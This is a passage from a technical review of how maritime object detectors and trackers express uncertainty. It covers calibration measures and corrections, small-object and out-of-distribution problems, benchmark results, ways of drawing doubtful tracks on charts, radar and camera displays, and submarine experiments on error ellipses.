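ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share real in bin b − average score in bin b|

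Here n_b is the number of reports in bin b and N is the total. The result is 100/400 × 0.2 + 300/400 × 0 = 0.05, but an operator who sees only the high-scoring symbols still faces an error of 0.2. Detectors produce many low-scoring boxes, and Lane describes how these dominate the average. A variant that weights every bin equally would give 0.10 here.

Errors can also cancel out within a bin. Suppose 100 reports score 0.7, half of them of large ships and half of small craft. If 48 of the ships and 22 of the small craft are real, 70 of the 100 reports are right and the calibration error is zero. Yet a small craft scored 0.7 is real only 44% of the time. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) therefore sorts reports by the position and size of the box as well as by score. In one of its examples, the ordinary ECE was lower for a correction that ignored position (1.1%)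 than for one that used it (2.2%), although the second was designed to remove errors that vary with position.

Sorting reports into finer bins requires much more data. Dividing score, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height into five ranges each gives 3,125 bins to fill. Becktor and colleagues' test images include 170 of people and kayaks. If only ten kayak reports score 0.9 and seven are real, that is weak evidence of overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated detector would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

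### When is a report correct?

Testers usually count a report as correct if its overlap with the marked object, measured as IoU, is at least 0.5. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, show that this rule is too strict for tiny objects. If a box of 4 by 12 pixels is two pixels off sideways and one pixel off vertically, its IoU is 0.30, so it counts as a false alarm even though it marks the right spot. In infrared drone images of people, 83.8% of the detections that failed the overlap rule and had no other person to be confused with passed a rule based on the distance between the boxes. When Zhang and Su trained the detector to match its scores to the overlap rule, its calibration error rose, for example from 0.069 to 0.076 in the images where people stood out least.

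None of this was done at sea, but the same geometry applies to a buoy. In the 2026 thermal-camera challenge, the median navigational object measured 8.3 by 18.6 pixels. Shifting a box of that size three pixels sideways would lower its IoU to 0.47, and the test would count the detection of a real buoy as a false alarm. A reliability diagram can therefore make a detector look more overconfident about small objects than it is for a watchkeeper, who only needs the box to point at the buoy.

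Under some stricter measures, the score should equal the overlap itself, so a kayak that is certainly there should score 0.6 if its box overlaps the true outline by 60%. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) describes a detector's confidence as entangled with how well it places the box. If a supplier calls its scores calibrated, a buyer still needs to ask whether 0.6 reflects doubt that the boat is real or a poorly fitted box.

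### Correcting the scores

The simplest correction is temperature scaling. It converts each score s to a logit, z = ln(s / (1 − s)), divides the logit by a constant T, and converts the result back:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Temperature scaling turns the overconfident 0.9 into 0.7 when T is about 2.6. The same T turns 0.99 into 0.85 and leaves 0.5 unchanged, so it would not help a detector whose scores of 0.5 are wrong. Logistic calibration adds an offset, so it can correct those scores too. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) notes that temperature scaling was designed for choosing among several classes, and focuses on logistic calibration and two other methods. One of the other two, histogram binning, groups scores into bins and replaces each score with the observed frequency of correct detections in its bin.

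Corrections to a detector's confidence scores can also depend on the size and position of the box, so that a small box near the edge of the image is adjusted differently from a large one in the middle. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) corrects a bias that depends on box size. It warns that fitting a correction to the training images does not make a detector well calibrated, because the detector does better on those images than on new ones. The correction needs to be fitted to labelled images that were not used in training.

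Other methods, such as *Cal-DETR*, build calibration into training. Zhang and Su cite a comparison on everyday photographs in which isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises, had a detection calibration error more than seven percentage points lower than *Cal-DETR*'s. But they got their own best results by combining a training method with a later correction.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so it doesn't help the detector find more boats. It can also remove boats from the screen. After the correction, all 100 reports in the example have a score of 0.7. If the display's threshold stays at 0.8, all 100 disappear, including the 70 that are real.

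### New waters, new weather, a new camera

Suppose a detector is calibrated on images from a sheltered harbour, where 80% of the detections it scores at 0.8 are boats and the rest are waves. The ship then sails into rougher water, where wave patches that score 0.8 are ten times as common relative to boats with that score. The odds of a boat fall from 4:1 to 0.4:1, so a score of 0.8 now means a 29% chance of a boat, even though the detector and the appearance of the boats have not changed. Haze or a camera with a different resolution can also change how boats look.

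Recalibrating a detector for new conditions requires labelled images from those conditions, and these are scarce. In their review of navigation in restricted visibility, Liu and colleagues list benchmarks for such conditions among the field's open needs. Existing datasets are also hard to combine. *A comprehensive review of datasets and deep learning techniques for vision* (2024) compared the objects labelled in maritime datasets and found very little overlap beyond general classes such as "ship". Someone who has calibrated a detector's kayak scores on one dataset may therefore find no labelled kayaks in another to recalibrate them with.

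Training methods may cope better with change than corrections applied after training do. *Beyond Classification* (2023) reports that they have done so for classifiers. Together with the comparison that Zhang and Su cite, this suggests that the method that works best on familiar images may not work best in new waters.

### Objects unlike anything in the training images

*A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) gives the example of a flock of sheep crossing the road in front of a detector trained to detect only cars and pedestrians. A drifting container could be the maritime equivalent. Two kinds of method are designed to indicate when a network's input differs from its training data.

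An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. This assumes that the networks make different mistakes. If none of them was trained on images of containers, they may all classify a container as a wave. Ensembles are also slow. The top three entries in the 2026 thermal-camera challenge each combined between six and eleven models, although they did so to improve accuracy rather than to measure uncertainty. The winner processed about 0.01 images per second on a data-centre processor. At that rate, a ship at 19 knots covers almost a kilometre between images. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with less computation by running a single network several times with different neurons switched off at random.

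Out-of-distribution detection scores each input by how closely it resembles the training data. It relies on the assumption that unfamiliar objects produce measurably different outputs from the network. Becktor and colleagues tested this on ship images. They set the threshold so that the classifier accepted 95% of the familiar objects, then counted how many unfamiliar images it also accepted. An ordinary network accepted 55% of them. Training with artificial outliers and using ten dropout runs reduced this to 31%.

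They then added a technique called logit normalisation. On a standard collection of everyday images, it cut the share of foreign images wrongly accepted as familiar from 24% to 13%. On ship images, that share rose from 32% to 89%. The classifier still labelled about 97% of the familiar objects correctly, and they describe it as well calibrated, though they give no calibration error. If they are right, good calibration on familiar objects gives little protection against unfamiliar ones. They suspect the rise was caused by their ship collection, which is small and has few buoys or people on the water. The foreign images, such as textures, house numbers and rooms, were also easy to tell apart from the familiar objects, since a container among waves looks much more like a boat than a house number does.

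### How a calibrated detector can miss most kayaks

In a system that detects objects first and classifies them second, a kayak that the detector misses never reaches the out-of-distribution test. The usual calibration error doesn't include it either. Suppose the test images contain 100 kayaks. Detector A reports ten, each with a score of 0.8, and eight are real. Detector B reports 100, each also with a score of 0.8, and 80 are real. Both have a calibration error of zero, but A misses 92 kayaks and B misses 20.

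Precision and recall separate the two:

precision = correct reports / all reports

recall = objects found / all objects present

Detectors A and B both have a precision of 80%. Recall, the probability of detection measured on a particular set of images, is 8% for A and 80% for B.

Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023), in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*, call the usual property local calibration, because it covers only the boxes that the detector returns. Global calibration would also require the rest of the image to be as empty as the lack of boxes implies. One of their measures treats each missed object as if the detector had given it a score of 0. It adds up the squared errors of all the scores, where the right score is 1 for a real object and 0 for a false alarm. Lower totals are better, and detector A gets 93.6 while detector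 B gets 36. The measure requires people to have marked the kayaks that the detector missed, so it can compare detectors in tests before a voyage but cannot flag a missed kayak at sea.

Scores give some information about objects that the software found and then discarded. If 1,000 discarded boxes each have a calibrated score of 0.05, about 50 of them contain real objects. Lowering the threshold to show those 50 would also show about 950 false alarms. This estimate doesn't include objects for which the detector never proposed a box, such as a kayak it missed entirely.

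ISO 16273, the international standard for ships' night-vision equipment, uses a measure like recall. According to the *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors and AI Assistance*, the standard requires a human observer using the equipment to detect a specified target nine times out of ten under voyage conditions. For detection software, the report uses average precision instead.

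### What average precision hides

To calculate average precision, a tester lowers the threshold step by step, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. The result depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score, for example, would turn 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.5 into 0.25. A calibrated detector would then no longer be calibrated, but its average precision would stay the same.

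Average precision can also hide misses. Suppose two detectors are tested on 100 boats. The first finds 60 with no false alarms but misses the other 40 at every threshold. The second can find all 100, and 60% of its reports are correct at every threshold. Both have an average precision of 0.6, but only the second can show an operator every boat, along with about 67 false alarms.

When there are several classes, testers average the results again across classes. A detector with an average precision of 0.9 on each of seven kinds of vessel and 0.2 on kayaks has a mean of 0.81. If kayaks share a class with ferries, there is no separate result for kayaks.

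### What maritime tests report

The MaCVi workshops run public competitions on maritime images. Two of their challenges give precision and recall:

| Challenge | Entry | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buoys marked on the chart (2026) | First place | 92% | 69% |
| Buoys marked on the chart (2026) | Second place | 86% | 76% |
| Obstacles on the water (2025) | First place | 82% | 88% |
| Obstacles on the water (2025) | Second place | 83% | 80% |
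| Obstacles on the water (2025) | Third place | 78% | 84% |

The buoy results are more worrying because the top-ranked entry missed three in ten buoys, even though the entrants' software received each buoy's charted position. A kayak has no charted position to guide the search. Another entry missed fewer buoys but came second because half the overall score depended on how well the boxes fitted.

The obstacle challenge used LaRS, a collection of images from the viewpoint of a small uncrewed vessel, and counted every obstacle equally regardless of size. Entries differed most on small obstacles. The second-placed system produced the fewest false alarms for these but also detected fewer obstacles overall.

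In a harder LaRS challenge in 2026, models had to outline each obstacle and identify its type. The moving obstacles included swimmers, rowing boats and paddle boards. The winner scored 95.8 out of 100 on water, sky and fixed obstacles but only 37.7 on moving ones. Its overall score of 53.5 is an average over both groups. Detection rates were lowest for the smallest obstacles, which were also the most common.

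Size was the main difficulty in the thermal-camera challenge too. Its images come from German, British and Dutch waters, and 63.4% of the marked objects are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. The winner's average precision was 0.83 when an IoU of 0.5 was enough to count as a match, but 0.49 when averaged over stricter IoU thresholds. All entries did better on vessels than on navigational objects. The dataset has only these two classes, so it gives no separate results for kayaks or swimmers.

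These challenges rank entries by how well they find, outline and label objects, and none ranks them by calibration. Published calibration figures for maritime detectors seem to be rare. The organisers of the thermal-camera challenge could probably calculate some quickly, since they have the correct answers and every entrant had to submit a confidence score with each box.

### Can a detector come with a guaranteed miss rate?

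Conformal methods give guarantees without assuming that the scores are calibrated. The developer runs the detector on a separate set of labelled calibration images and measures how unusual each correct answer is given the detector's output. The method uses these measurements to set a limit, then returns every answer within that limit for a new object. The output might be "buoy or kayak" instead of a single label, or a box with a margin around it. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies the approach to aircraft cameras and states its main assumption, exchangeability, which means that the new image must be like one more draw from the same pool as the calibration images. Calibration images from a sunny harbour don't meet this condition for a night in the North Sea, and a thousand consecutive frames of one ferry are much less useful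 for calibration than images of a thousand different vessels.

Conformal prediction's guarantee applies to the method over many images, not to any one bounding box. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that if the method is adapted to return a single answer, it will assign very high confidence to an input unlike anything in the training data.

A related method, conformal risk control, can limit the miss rate. It lowers the detector's threshold until the misses on the calibration images are few enough. If each of n images contains one object and the target miss rate is α, the condition is

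(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration images and a target miss rate of 10%, the detector may miss at most nine objects in those images. If the images are exchangeable, the chance of missing the object in the next image is no more than 10%, averaged over possible calibration sets. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) applies both methods to railway signals.

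Lowering the threshold helps only with objects for which the detector has proposed a box. If it proposes none for 20 of the 99 objects, no threshold meets the target, but the developer finds this out before the ship sails. A more serious problem for small craft is that the limit applies to the average over all objects. Suppose 95% of the objects are ships, of which the detector misses 2%, and 5% are kayaks, of which it misses 80%. The overall miss rate is 5.9%, which is within the target. A separate 10% limit for kayaks would need at least nine calibration images of kayaks even if the detector missed none of them, and many more if it missed some. Those images would have to be taken at the ranges and in the sea states expected in operation.

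## How can uncertainty be drawn on a chart, a radar picture and a camera image?

A tracker can supply a covariance and an existence probability, and a well-tested detector can supply a calibrated score, but a designer still has to turn these figures into marks on a crowded picture. *A Strategy for Uncertainty Visualization Design* (Lapinski, 2009) describes an attempt to do this for the Recognized Maritime Picture, a map of shipping that Canadian military operations centres compile from radar, surveillance flights, ships' broadcasts and voluntary reports. The map's symbols were about 5 mm across and showed almost nothing about uncertainty, so every position looked current and every source reliable. Two ships shown side by side could be far apart at sea, because one position was much older than the other.

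According to Lapinski, a designer should first decide how much the operator needs to know. The operator may only need to know that an object is uncertain, or may need to compare degrees of uncertainty or read off a value. The Canadian operators had to choose which ships to investigate, so comparing degrees was enough. A watchkeeper judging a close pass needs a distance in miles. Marking a track as "doubtful" may be enough to make someone check whether it is real with binoculars or the zoom camera.

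### Symbols already on the screen

New marks have to fit in with the symbols mariners already know. *Visual Encoding of Automatic Identification System (AIS) Data for Radar Systems* (Last, Hering-Bertram and colleagues) describes the AIS symbols that IMO recommended in 2004. A vessel under way appears as a triangle with a line showing its heading, a small flag on that line if it is turning, and a dashed line for its course and speed. A lost target, which has sent no AIS message for a certain time, has a separate symbol. A dangerous target is bold and red and flashes until the operator acknowledges it.

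Only the lost-target symbol expresses doubt, and it appears only when the time limit runs out. Until then, a triangle based on a two-second-old report looks the same as one based on a much older report. The triangle doesn't show how accurate the position is or whether the ship's name is right. It also doesn't show whether radar confirms the ship, because a ship tracked by both radar and AIS gets the same triangle by default. On a radar screen, the watchkeeper can look for an echo under the triangle, although Last and colleagues point out that weather or a passing object may hide the echo. The watchkeeper can't make this check on a chart without a radar overlay.

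Some symbols look more exact than the data behind them. When a ship transmits neither its heading nor its course, the software has no correct direction in which to point the ship's triangle. IMO's guidelines also allow a true-scale outline of the ship, but its dimensions come from figures that someone typed in when first configuring the AIS equipment.

Few colours are available to show uncertainty, also because many already have a meaning. Almost all radars use bright green for active AIS targets, and red means danger. Last and colleagues propose blue for pilot vessels and tugs and magenta for rescue and law-enforcement vessels, and they advise against using more than four colours. They also propose filling a ship's triangle with translucent colour once it has transmitted its type. On such a display, a paler fill for doubtful tracks could look like missing type information. A traffic-light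 code for confidence would be worse, because a red symbol could mean either poor data or imminent collision.

### Changing a symbol or adding to it

Chung and Wark (2016), in *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support*, a review for the Australian defence forces, distinguish two main approaches. Intrinsic methods change the appearance of the symbol itself, for example its brightness, opacity, texture or shape. Extrinsic methods add something to it, such as an error bar or a small chart. Applied to a ship's display, the main options are:

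| Uncertain quantity | Change the symbol | Add a mark |
|---|---|---|
| Present position | Blurred edge | Error ellipse |
| Motion | Trail that fades with age | Fan of possible paths |
| Existence | Dashed or faded outline | Number, or a word such as "possible" |
| Identity | Generic symbol or degraded icon | Question mark, or a list of alternatives |
| Supporting sensors | Different outline for each source | Letter tags |

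Changing a symbol to show uncertainty takes up no extra space, but it also changes how noticeable the object is. If a display fades doubtful tracks, a small boat in heavy clutter, which the watchkeeper most needs to check, becomes one of the faintest symbols on the screen. To show doubt without hiding the object, a designer has to choose a change that keeps the symbol's contrast, such as a dashed outline.

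An added mark leaves the original symbol as visible as before and can carry more detail, but it clutters the display. With 40 vessels in view, an ellipse and a number for each would put 80 more marks on the screen. On a radar picture, these marks could also hide other echoes, such as the faint return of a nearby boat. The usual ways of reducing clutter also create uncertainty. Chung and Wark note, for example, that merging nearby objects into a single symbol leaves the picture incomplete.

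Displays can also hide the details until the operator points at a symbol, as ordinary radars already do. This keeps the picture clean, but the operator must already have a reason to query that symbol. This method can't be the only cue under Lapinski's requirements, which call for marks that operators understand immediately, without further action.

Sound can convey information without covering any of the display. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes a Norwegian interface for remote operation that combines a panoramic display with spatial audio. A designer could use such audio to indicate the direction of a doubtful track. But in a control room that already has audible alarms, an operator might soon learn to ignore the sound if these tracks often turn out to be waves.

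### Position and motion

An error ellipse can show the uncertainty in a position, but at many scales it is too small to see. According to Last and colleagues, a professional radar screen commonly measures 19 inches and has 1280 by 1024 pixels. Each pixel on such a screen is about 0.29 mm wide, so a 5 mm symbol is about 17 pixels wide. On the 12-mile range, one pixel represents about 43 m if the picture fills the height of the screen.

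The small boat two miles away has a one-sigma radar position error of 65 m sideways and 20 m in range, so its 95% ellipse measures about 320 m by 100 m. On the 12-mile range scale, the ellipse is 7 pixels by 2 and disappears beneath the boat's symbol. On the 3-mile scale, it is 29 pixels by 9, and its ends stick out on either side of the symbol.

Old reports produce much larger regions. Lapinski gives the fictitious example of a source that reports each ship's position every 30 minutes. A ship making 12 knots can travel six miles between reports, so just before the next one it could be anywhere within six miles of its symbol. GPS accuracy of 15 m makes no practical difference. An ellipse that includes only the sensor's error would be badly misleading, so the designer has to make the ellipse grow with the time since the last report.

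A fading trail shows where a track has been, and it needs no probability calculation. Echoes from a real boat tend to form a line, whereas echoes from waves jump about. Gaps in the trail show which sweeps detected nothing. The display has to draw the individual detections, because a trail of the tracker's estimates would look smoother than the detections after the filter had averaged out much of the scatter.

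A fan shows where the object could go. Suppose the boat is making about 6 knots and its course is known to within 30° either way, with 95% probability. After six minutes it has travelled 0.6 miles and the fan is about 0.6 miles wide. That is 26 pixels even on the 12-mile range, where the ellipse was invisible. The fan is therefore more useful than the ellipse for planning a manoeuvre, but fans overlap quickly in heavy traffic. This fan also doesn't allow for the boat changing course.

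On a camera image, uncertainty in distance lies along the line of sight, so a box around the boat can't show it. A track based on the camera alone can have a tight, steady box even if the distance is wrong by 700 m. On a chart, the same uncertainty would appear as a long streak pointing away from the ship.

The bearing error of a radar track can be much wider than the target in a camera image. If the error is 1° (one sigma), the 95% band is almost 4° wide, which is about 275 pixels at the 70 pixels per degree that Jokela and Kauvo specify. A ten-metre boat seen side-on from two nautical miles away is only 11 pixels long. If the software draws a small box in the middle of the band, the operator may find only water inside it and conclude that the radar track is false.

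### Existence and identity

A display needs different marks for uncertainty about whether an object is there and uncertainty about what it is. A watchkeeper still has to avoid a buoy labelled as a boat, but doesn't have to avoid a wave with the same label. Common test measures combine the two kinds of error. In the *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors and AI Assistance*, for example, a false positive can be either an object that doesn't exist or a real object with the wrong label.

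A dashed outline can show that an object may not exist, and it stays readable when the crew dims the screen at night. But IMO's AIS symbol already uses a dashed line for course and speed. Fading has more problems. It can suggest age, because trails fade with age, and its appearance depends on the light in the room. According to Last and colleagues, radar hardware also cannot render smoothly shaded objects.

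Sources differ on whether to use blur to show uncertainty. Chung and Wark suggest combining blurring, opacity and degraded icons to show several kinds of uncertainty about incident reports in a military headquarters, but Lapinski's requirements forbid blurring. Symbol size may explain the difference, because blur on a symbol only 17 pixels wide could easily be mistaken for poor screen quality.

For identity, the designer can degrade the icon or replace it. A degraded icon might be a sailing boat with parts missing. It still looks like a sailing boat, so it weakens the label without withdrawing it. A generic symbol withdraws the specific label and keeps whatever the software is reasonably sure of. Suppose the classifier gives these scores:

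- sailing boat: 0.50
- motor boat: 0.35
- buoy: 0.15

No single label is convincing, but the scores for the two kinds of boat add up to 0.85. If the scores are calibrated, a generic boat symbol is right 85% of the time, compared with 50% for a sailing boat symbol. However, the generic symbol doesn't show whether the boat is a sailing boat, which the watchkeeper may need to know because a ship under engine normally has to keep out of the way of a sailing vessel under the collision regulations. The watchkeeper would have to look at the image to find out which rule applies.

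A number such as 0.6 is compact and easy to compare with another, but it needs a label because it could be an existence probability, a detection confidence, a classification confidence or the product of the last two. A second decimal place would imply an accuracy that few maritime tests could support.

Verbal grades avoid false precision, but they need published meanings, such as "probable" for an existence probability of at least 0.7 and "possible" for anything lower. Grades can also flicker. For a boat that returns an echo in half of the radar's sweeps, two empty sweeps lower an existence probability of 0.90 to 0.69, which changes the grade from "probable" to "possible". A convincing echo on the next sweep could raise the probability to 0.96 and restore the "probable" grade. Setting a lower limit for downgrading than for upgrading would steady the display, but some grades would lag behind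 the evidence.

### Which sensors support the track?

Letter tags can show where a track comes from, for example R for radar, A for AIS and C for camera. When radar and AIS disagree, the screen can split one ship into two symbols without an alarm. A line joining their tags could show that the software had previously treated the two as one ship.

A missing tag is ambiguous. If a kayak three miles away has an R but no C, the camera may have had a clear view and found nothing, or the kayak may have been too small for it to detect. Only the first case is evidence that the kayak isn't there. The tags therefore need to show whether the sensor detected the object, should have detected it but didn't, or couldn't have detected it. To choose between the last two, the software needs a realistic probability of detection.

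Tags can also exaggerate how much the sensors agree. In NavEYE, for example, a track tagged "A R" would look like a position on which two sensors agree, even though the position came almost entirely from AIS.

### Several uncertainties in one symbol

The Canadian designers wanted to show three kinds of uncertainty on every contact: who it was, where it was, and how old the information was. Each kind had three levels, which makes 27 combinations for a symbol 5 mm across. They developed two designs, both attached to the existing contact symbol:

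| Uncertainty | "Lego" design | "Rectangle" design |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Colour of the blocks | Colour of the rectangle |
| Age of the information | Number of vertical blocks | Position of a black circle, left to right |
| Position | Number of horizontal blocks | Size of the black circle |

A larger circle marks a less certain position, as with an error ellipse. The colours follow a modified traffic-light scheme that omits red because red already had a meaning on the map. The requirements also ruled out flashing and discouraged letters and numbers. Operators had to be able to read each level by itself and without relying on long-term memory. Lapinski reports that non-experts tested on both designs achieved high accuracy.

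In the Rectangle design, the circle moves to the right as information gets older, and on a map an operator might mistake this for movement or an offset to the east. Lapinski explains that the team found no clear convention for whether age should increase to the left or right.

The marks for age and position uncertainty also overlap, because a position becomes less certain as it gets older. An operator who sees both marks at their highest level could count the same uncertainty twice. It is still useful to separate them, because a new report replaces old information but doesn't make an inaccurate sensor more accurate.

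These designs offer ways to display uncertainty but no way to calculate it. In the first test, the team assigned the levels at random. For the second, with people who used and maintained the map, they based the levels on the reliability of each source and on how operators treat data of different ages. They left rigorous calculation for later. Neither design has a mark for uncertainty about whether a contact exists, although Lapinski lists false contact reports among the causes of uncertainty. Adding such a mark with three levels would raise the number of combinations to 81. Chung and Wark found little guidance on how to show several kinds of uncertainty on one display.

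### What remote-ferry displays show

Park, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Designing HMI for remote operation of urban autonomous ferries with CRIOP*, describe the development of the human-machine interface (HMI) for MF *Estelle*, which they call the world's first commercial autonomous ferry. A 2022 public trial of another ferry, *milliAmpere2*, had shown that people needed a clear display of the system's status and decisions. The team then designed one for *Estelle*, although nobody had yet defined the operator's job. After *Estelle* had been in service for more than a year, they held a workshop on moving the operator ashore. The results emphasised automation transparency, meaning that the operator can understand what the automation is doing and why.

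A screen can show the ferry's decision to give way to a boat without showing how likely it is that the boat exists. Park and colleagues' summary does not specify whether *Estelle*'s display includes a detection score.

Porathe (2022), in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*, sketches a Quickly Getting into the Loop Display (QGILD) for an operator whom an alarm has just called to the console. An icon at the top left shows the problem. For a close encounter, the icon shows the other ship's type, size and angle as they would appear from the bridge. A countdown shows the time left before the automation acts, 36 seconds in Porathe's example. Text explains the situation and the planned action, alongside a map or camera view.

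None of the display elements that Porathe describes shows confidence. If a classifier were only 50% sure that an object was a sailing boat, the QGILD would still show the operator a clear picture of a sailing boat, and with 36 seconds left, few operators would stop to question it. A generic icon for low scores would reduce the problem without adding anything to the screen. Porathe acknowledges that the display will not appear if the system has not detected a developing situation.

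Two master's theses at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg present display designs for Cstrider, which is developing small passenger ferries. *Designing a Remote Supervisory Operation Interface for Autonomous Urban Passenger Ferries* (Yang, 2026) describes a shore workstation with two main screens and five smaller ones, each of which follows one ferry. When a ferry needs a decision, a panel shows the system's recommendation, reasons, confidence level and known limitations. Sensor status and camera views appear as supporting evidence, so the operator can check the recommendation against the image.

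Yang's prototype displays confidence in a recommendation, which can differ greatly from confidence in a detection. The software may detect a possible kayak ahead with low confidence and still recommend with 95% confidence that the ferry stop. An operator who mistakes the 95% for the probability of a kayak may wrongly conclude that the system was overconfident if no kayak appears. Two participants from the Cstrider project reviewed the prototype and found its general logic understandable, but nobody has tested it in operation.

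In *Information at Hand*, Arvidsson (2025) designed a portable display for a navigator who stays on board but has other duties. The main elements the thesis lists are a timetable, alerts and controls, with battery and gangway information in the later version, but no detection scores. The navigator would probably learn of doubt about an object only if the system issued an alert about it. Maritime professionals who sorted example anomalies by severity often disagreed about the right level, so the alert level might be a poor substitute for a confidence cue.

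### What electronic lookouts show

The *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors and AI Assistance* covers 26 camera-based systems that the German Federal Maritime and Hydrographic Agency (BSH) reviewed in 2023. Of these, 25 had a daylight camera, 11 had night vision and 15 used AI to detect objects. The underlying review in *BAnA Studie zur Bewertung von Algorithmen für nautische Anwendungen* (Koch, Stach and colleagues, 2024) relied on the manufacturers' public descriptions. The BSH report warns that marketing material may be biased and incomplete.

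The report compares products such as Orca AI, Sea.AI and Avikus HiNAS by the equipment they use: daylight cameras, night vision, radar or lidar, motion sensors and AIS. The comparison has no column for what the operator sees, so readers can't tell from it whether a product displays its confidence, applies a threshold to it without showing it, or converts it into a label.

Product descriptions tend to emphasise labels. Marine Business News reports that Sea.AI's software identifies and classifies objects, such as vessels and buoys, in optical and thermal camera images. The information comes from an announcement of a commercial partnership, and a confidence score may or may not appear beside the label. A buyer would have to ask for a demonstration with a doubtful object, because a large ship in good light would look much the same on any of these displays. According to the BSH report, the AI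 components of such systems are currently unregulated, and IMO experts have yet to discuss what level of detection performance is acceptable.

### One doubtful boat, drawn three ways

Suppose a ship's software has a track two miles off the port bow with an existence probability of 0.6. It may be a ten-metre boat. Radar and camera both contribute to the track, so if the boat is there, its position is well known, with a 95% ellipse of about 100 m by 32 m. The boat seems to be making 6 knots, on a course known to within 30° either way. The camera's detection confidence is 0.6, and the classification scores are those given earlier, with sailing boat highest at 0.50. There is no AIS signal.

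A chart can show the boat as a solid symbol with a fan. On the 3-mile range, the ellipse measures 9 pixels by 3 and disappears under the symbol, but the six-minute fan is 30 mm wide at its far end. The operator can see whether the ship's planned route crosses water that the boat could reach, and can alter course early. The drawing doesn't show the 40% chance that there is no boat. The operator may also treat the fan as a danger zone and the water outside it as safe, but even a boat that holds its course has a 5% chance of being outside the fan, and one that turns has a much higher chance. A wide fan can look more threatening than a narrow one, although the narrow one may belong to a boat on a definite collision course.

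On the radar picture, the object appears as a dashed generic symbol with the tags R and C. The dashes show that the object may not exist, and the generic shape leaves its type open. The echo remains visible inside the symbol, so the operator can see whether it comes back on each sweep. An operator used to solid symbols for confirmed ships may read the dashes as "less important". The probability of 0.6 already accounts for both sensors, but an operator may take the two tags as independent confirmation that should raise it. The missing A is very weak evidence against a boat this small, but an operator may give it more weight.

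**On the camera image**, uncertainty can be shown as a number on a box, such as "sailing boat 0.30". The number is the detection confidence multiplied by the classification confidence, 0.6 × 0.50. The box gives the operator a precise direction for pointing the binoculars or zoom camera. At 70 pixels per degree, the boat is only about 11 pixels long and 2 high, so the operator may not be able to confirm it without zooming in. marineforum reports that when objects fill only a few pixels, systems can't always tell a person in the water from interference. The operator may read 0.30 as a 30% chance that anything is there, when the true figure is 60%. If the display leaves out the number, the operator is likely to make the opposite mistake and treat a doubtful detection as a definite sailing boat.

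All three drawings depend on the display's threshold. If the display hides tracks with an existence probability below 0.7, the chart and the radar picture have no symbol for this boat, and the camera image may have no box.

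## Do navigators judge better when position uncertainty is drawn?

Experimental results are mixed. People sometimes estimate a distance better from a drawing than from words or a table, mostly when the problem is hard or they have little practice. How the uncertainty is drawn also changes what people do, and it's often unclear whether the change is an improvement.

Few experiments have used ships. Andre and Cutler (1998), in *Displaying Uncertainty in Advanced Navigation Systems*, noted that little human-factors research had dealt with uncertain information on ship, aircraft and car displays. They ran two initial studies to demonstrate that showing uncertainty is useful and to find the best way to draw different levels of it. They concluded that the value of future multi-sensor displays would depend on how well designers present uncertainty. Most of the other evidence comes from submarine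 simulations.

### Estimating range from a submarine

A submarine crew that wants to stay hidden listens for other vessels instead of sending out sound pulses. This passive sonar gives the direction of a noise but not its distance. To a stationary listener, a vessel two miles away at 5 knots and one four miles away on the same bearing and course at 10 knots produce the same series of bearings. The crew narrows the possibilities by manoeuvring and collecting more bearings, and software can draw the remaining possible positions as an ellipse. On a surface ship, the closest equivalent is a track based on a camera alone. The results carry over less well to radar tracks, which have much smaller range errors.

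Kirschenbaum and Arruda (1994), in *Effects of Graphic and Verbal Probability Information on Command Decision Making*, asked sixteen experienced submarine officers to act as commanders in eight simulated scenarios, with uncertainty either described in words or drawn as an ellipse. The officers estimated range better with the ellipse only when the sea was noisy and the environmental information was properly modelled. This is plausibly because there is less uncertainty to draw in quiet water, and if the model of the water is wrong, the ellipse is probably wrong too. The officers' confidence did not differ reliably between the two formats, so asking how sure they felt would not have revealed the benefit.

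Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues ran a follow-up study, *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2014), in which they cite the earlier result as an improvement in accuracy without mentioning its two conditions. They tested fifteen officers who taught at the US Submarine School. Seven were experts who taught the skills needed for the task, and eight taught other subjects, such as navigation. Each officer had to decide when the estimate of another vessel's position was good enough to act on. The screen always showed the single best estimate, with the uncertainty given either as a table of possible courses, speeds and ranges or as a drawing.

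The officers were more accurate when position uncertainty was drawn, but the difference was statistically significant only for the non-experts, who then did almost as well as the experts. The experiment included only seven experts, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit for them. Remote operators may resemble either group, because a master mariner knows radar plotting well but may never have used an error ellipse.

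Kirschenbaum and colleagues attribute the benefit to reduced mental effort, since a table leaves readers to build the picture in their heads. They argue that uncertainty should be shown in the same form as the problem, and cite an experiment by Mahan and colleagues on predicting when a ship would reach a pier. In the hardest conditions, an animation of the uncertainty helped, while spatial and numeric displays did not. If this argument is right, an ellipse should help a watchkeeper judge where a boat is but may not help much in judging the time to closest approach.

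Chung and Wark, by contrast, report that showing uncertainty improved decisions on relatively easy tasks but not on difficult ones, and that animation generally worked less well than static marks. "Difficult" may not mean the same thing in these studies. People have more to learn from a drawing of uncertainty when the data are noisy, but they may have no time to look at it when the decision is complicated.

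In *Displaying Uncertainty*, Prouty (2007) compared ten commanding or executive officers, ten department heads and ten fire control technicians, the enlisted specialists who help track other vessels. Across four scenarios, the groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they estimated range, but groups of ten are too small to rule out a moderate difference. Every participant saw an uncertainty ellipse, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ellipse helped.

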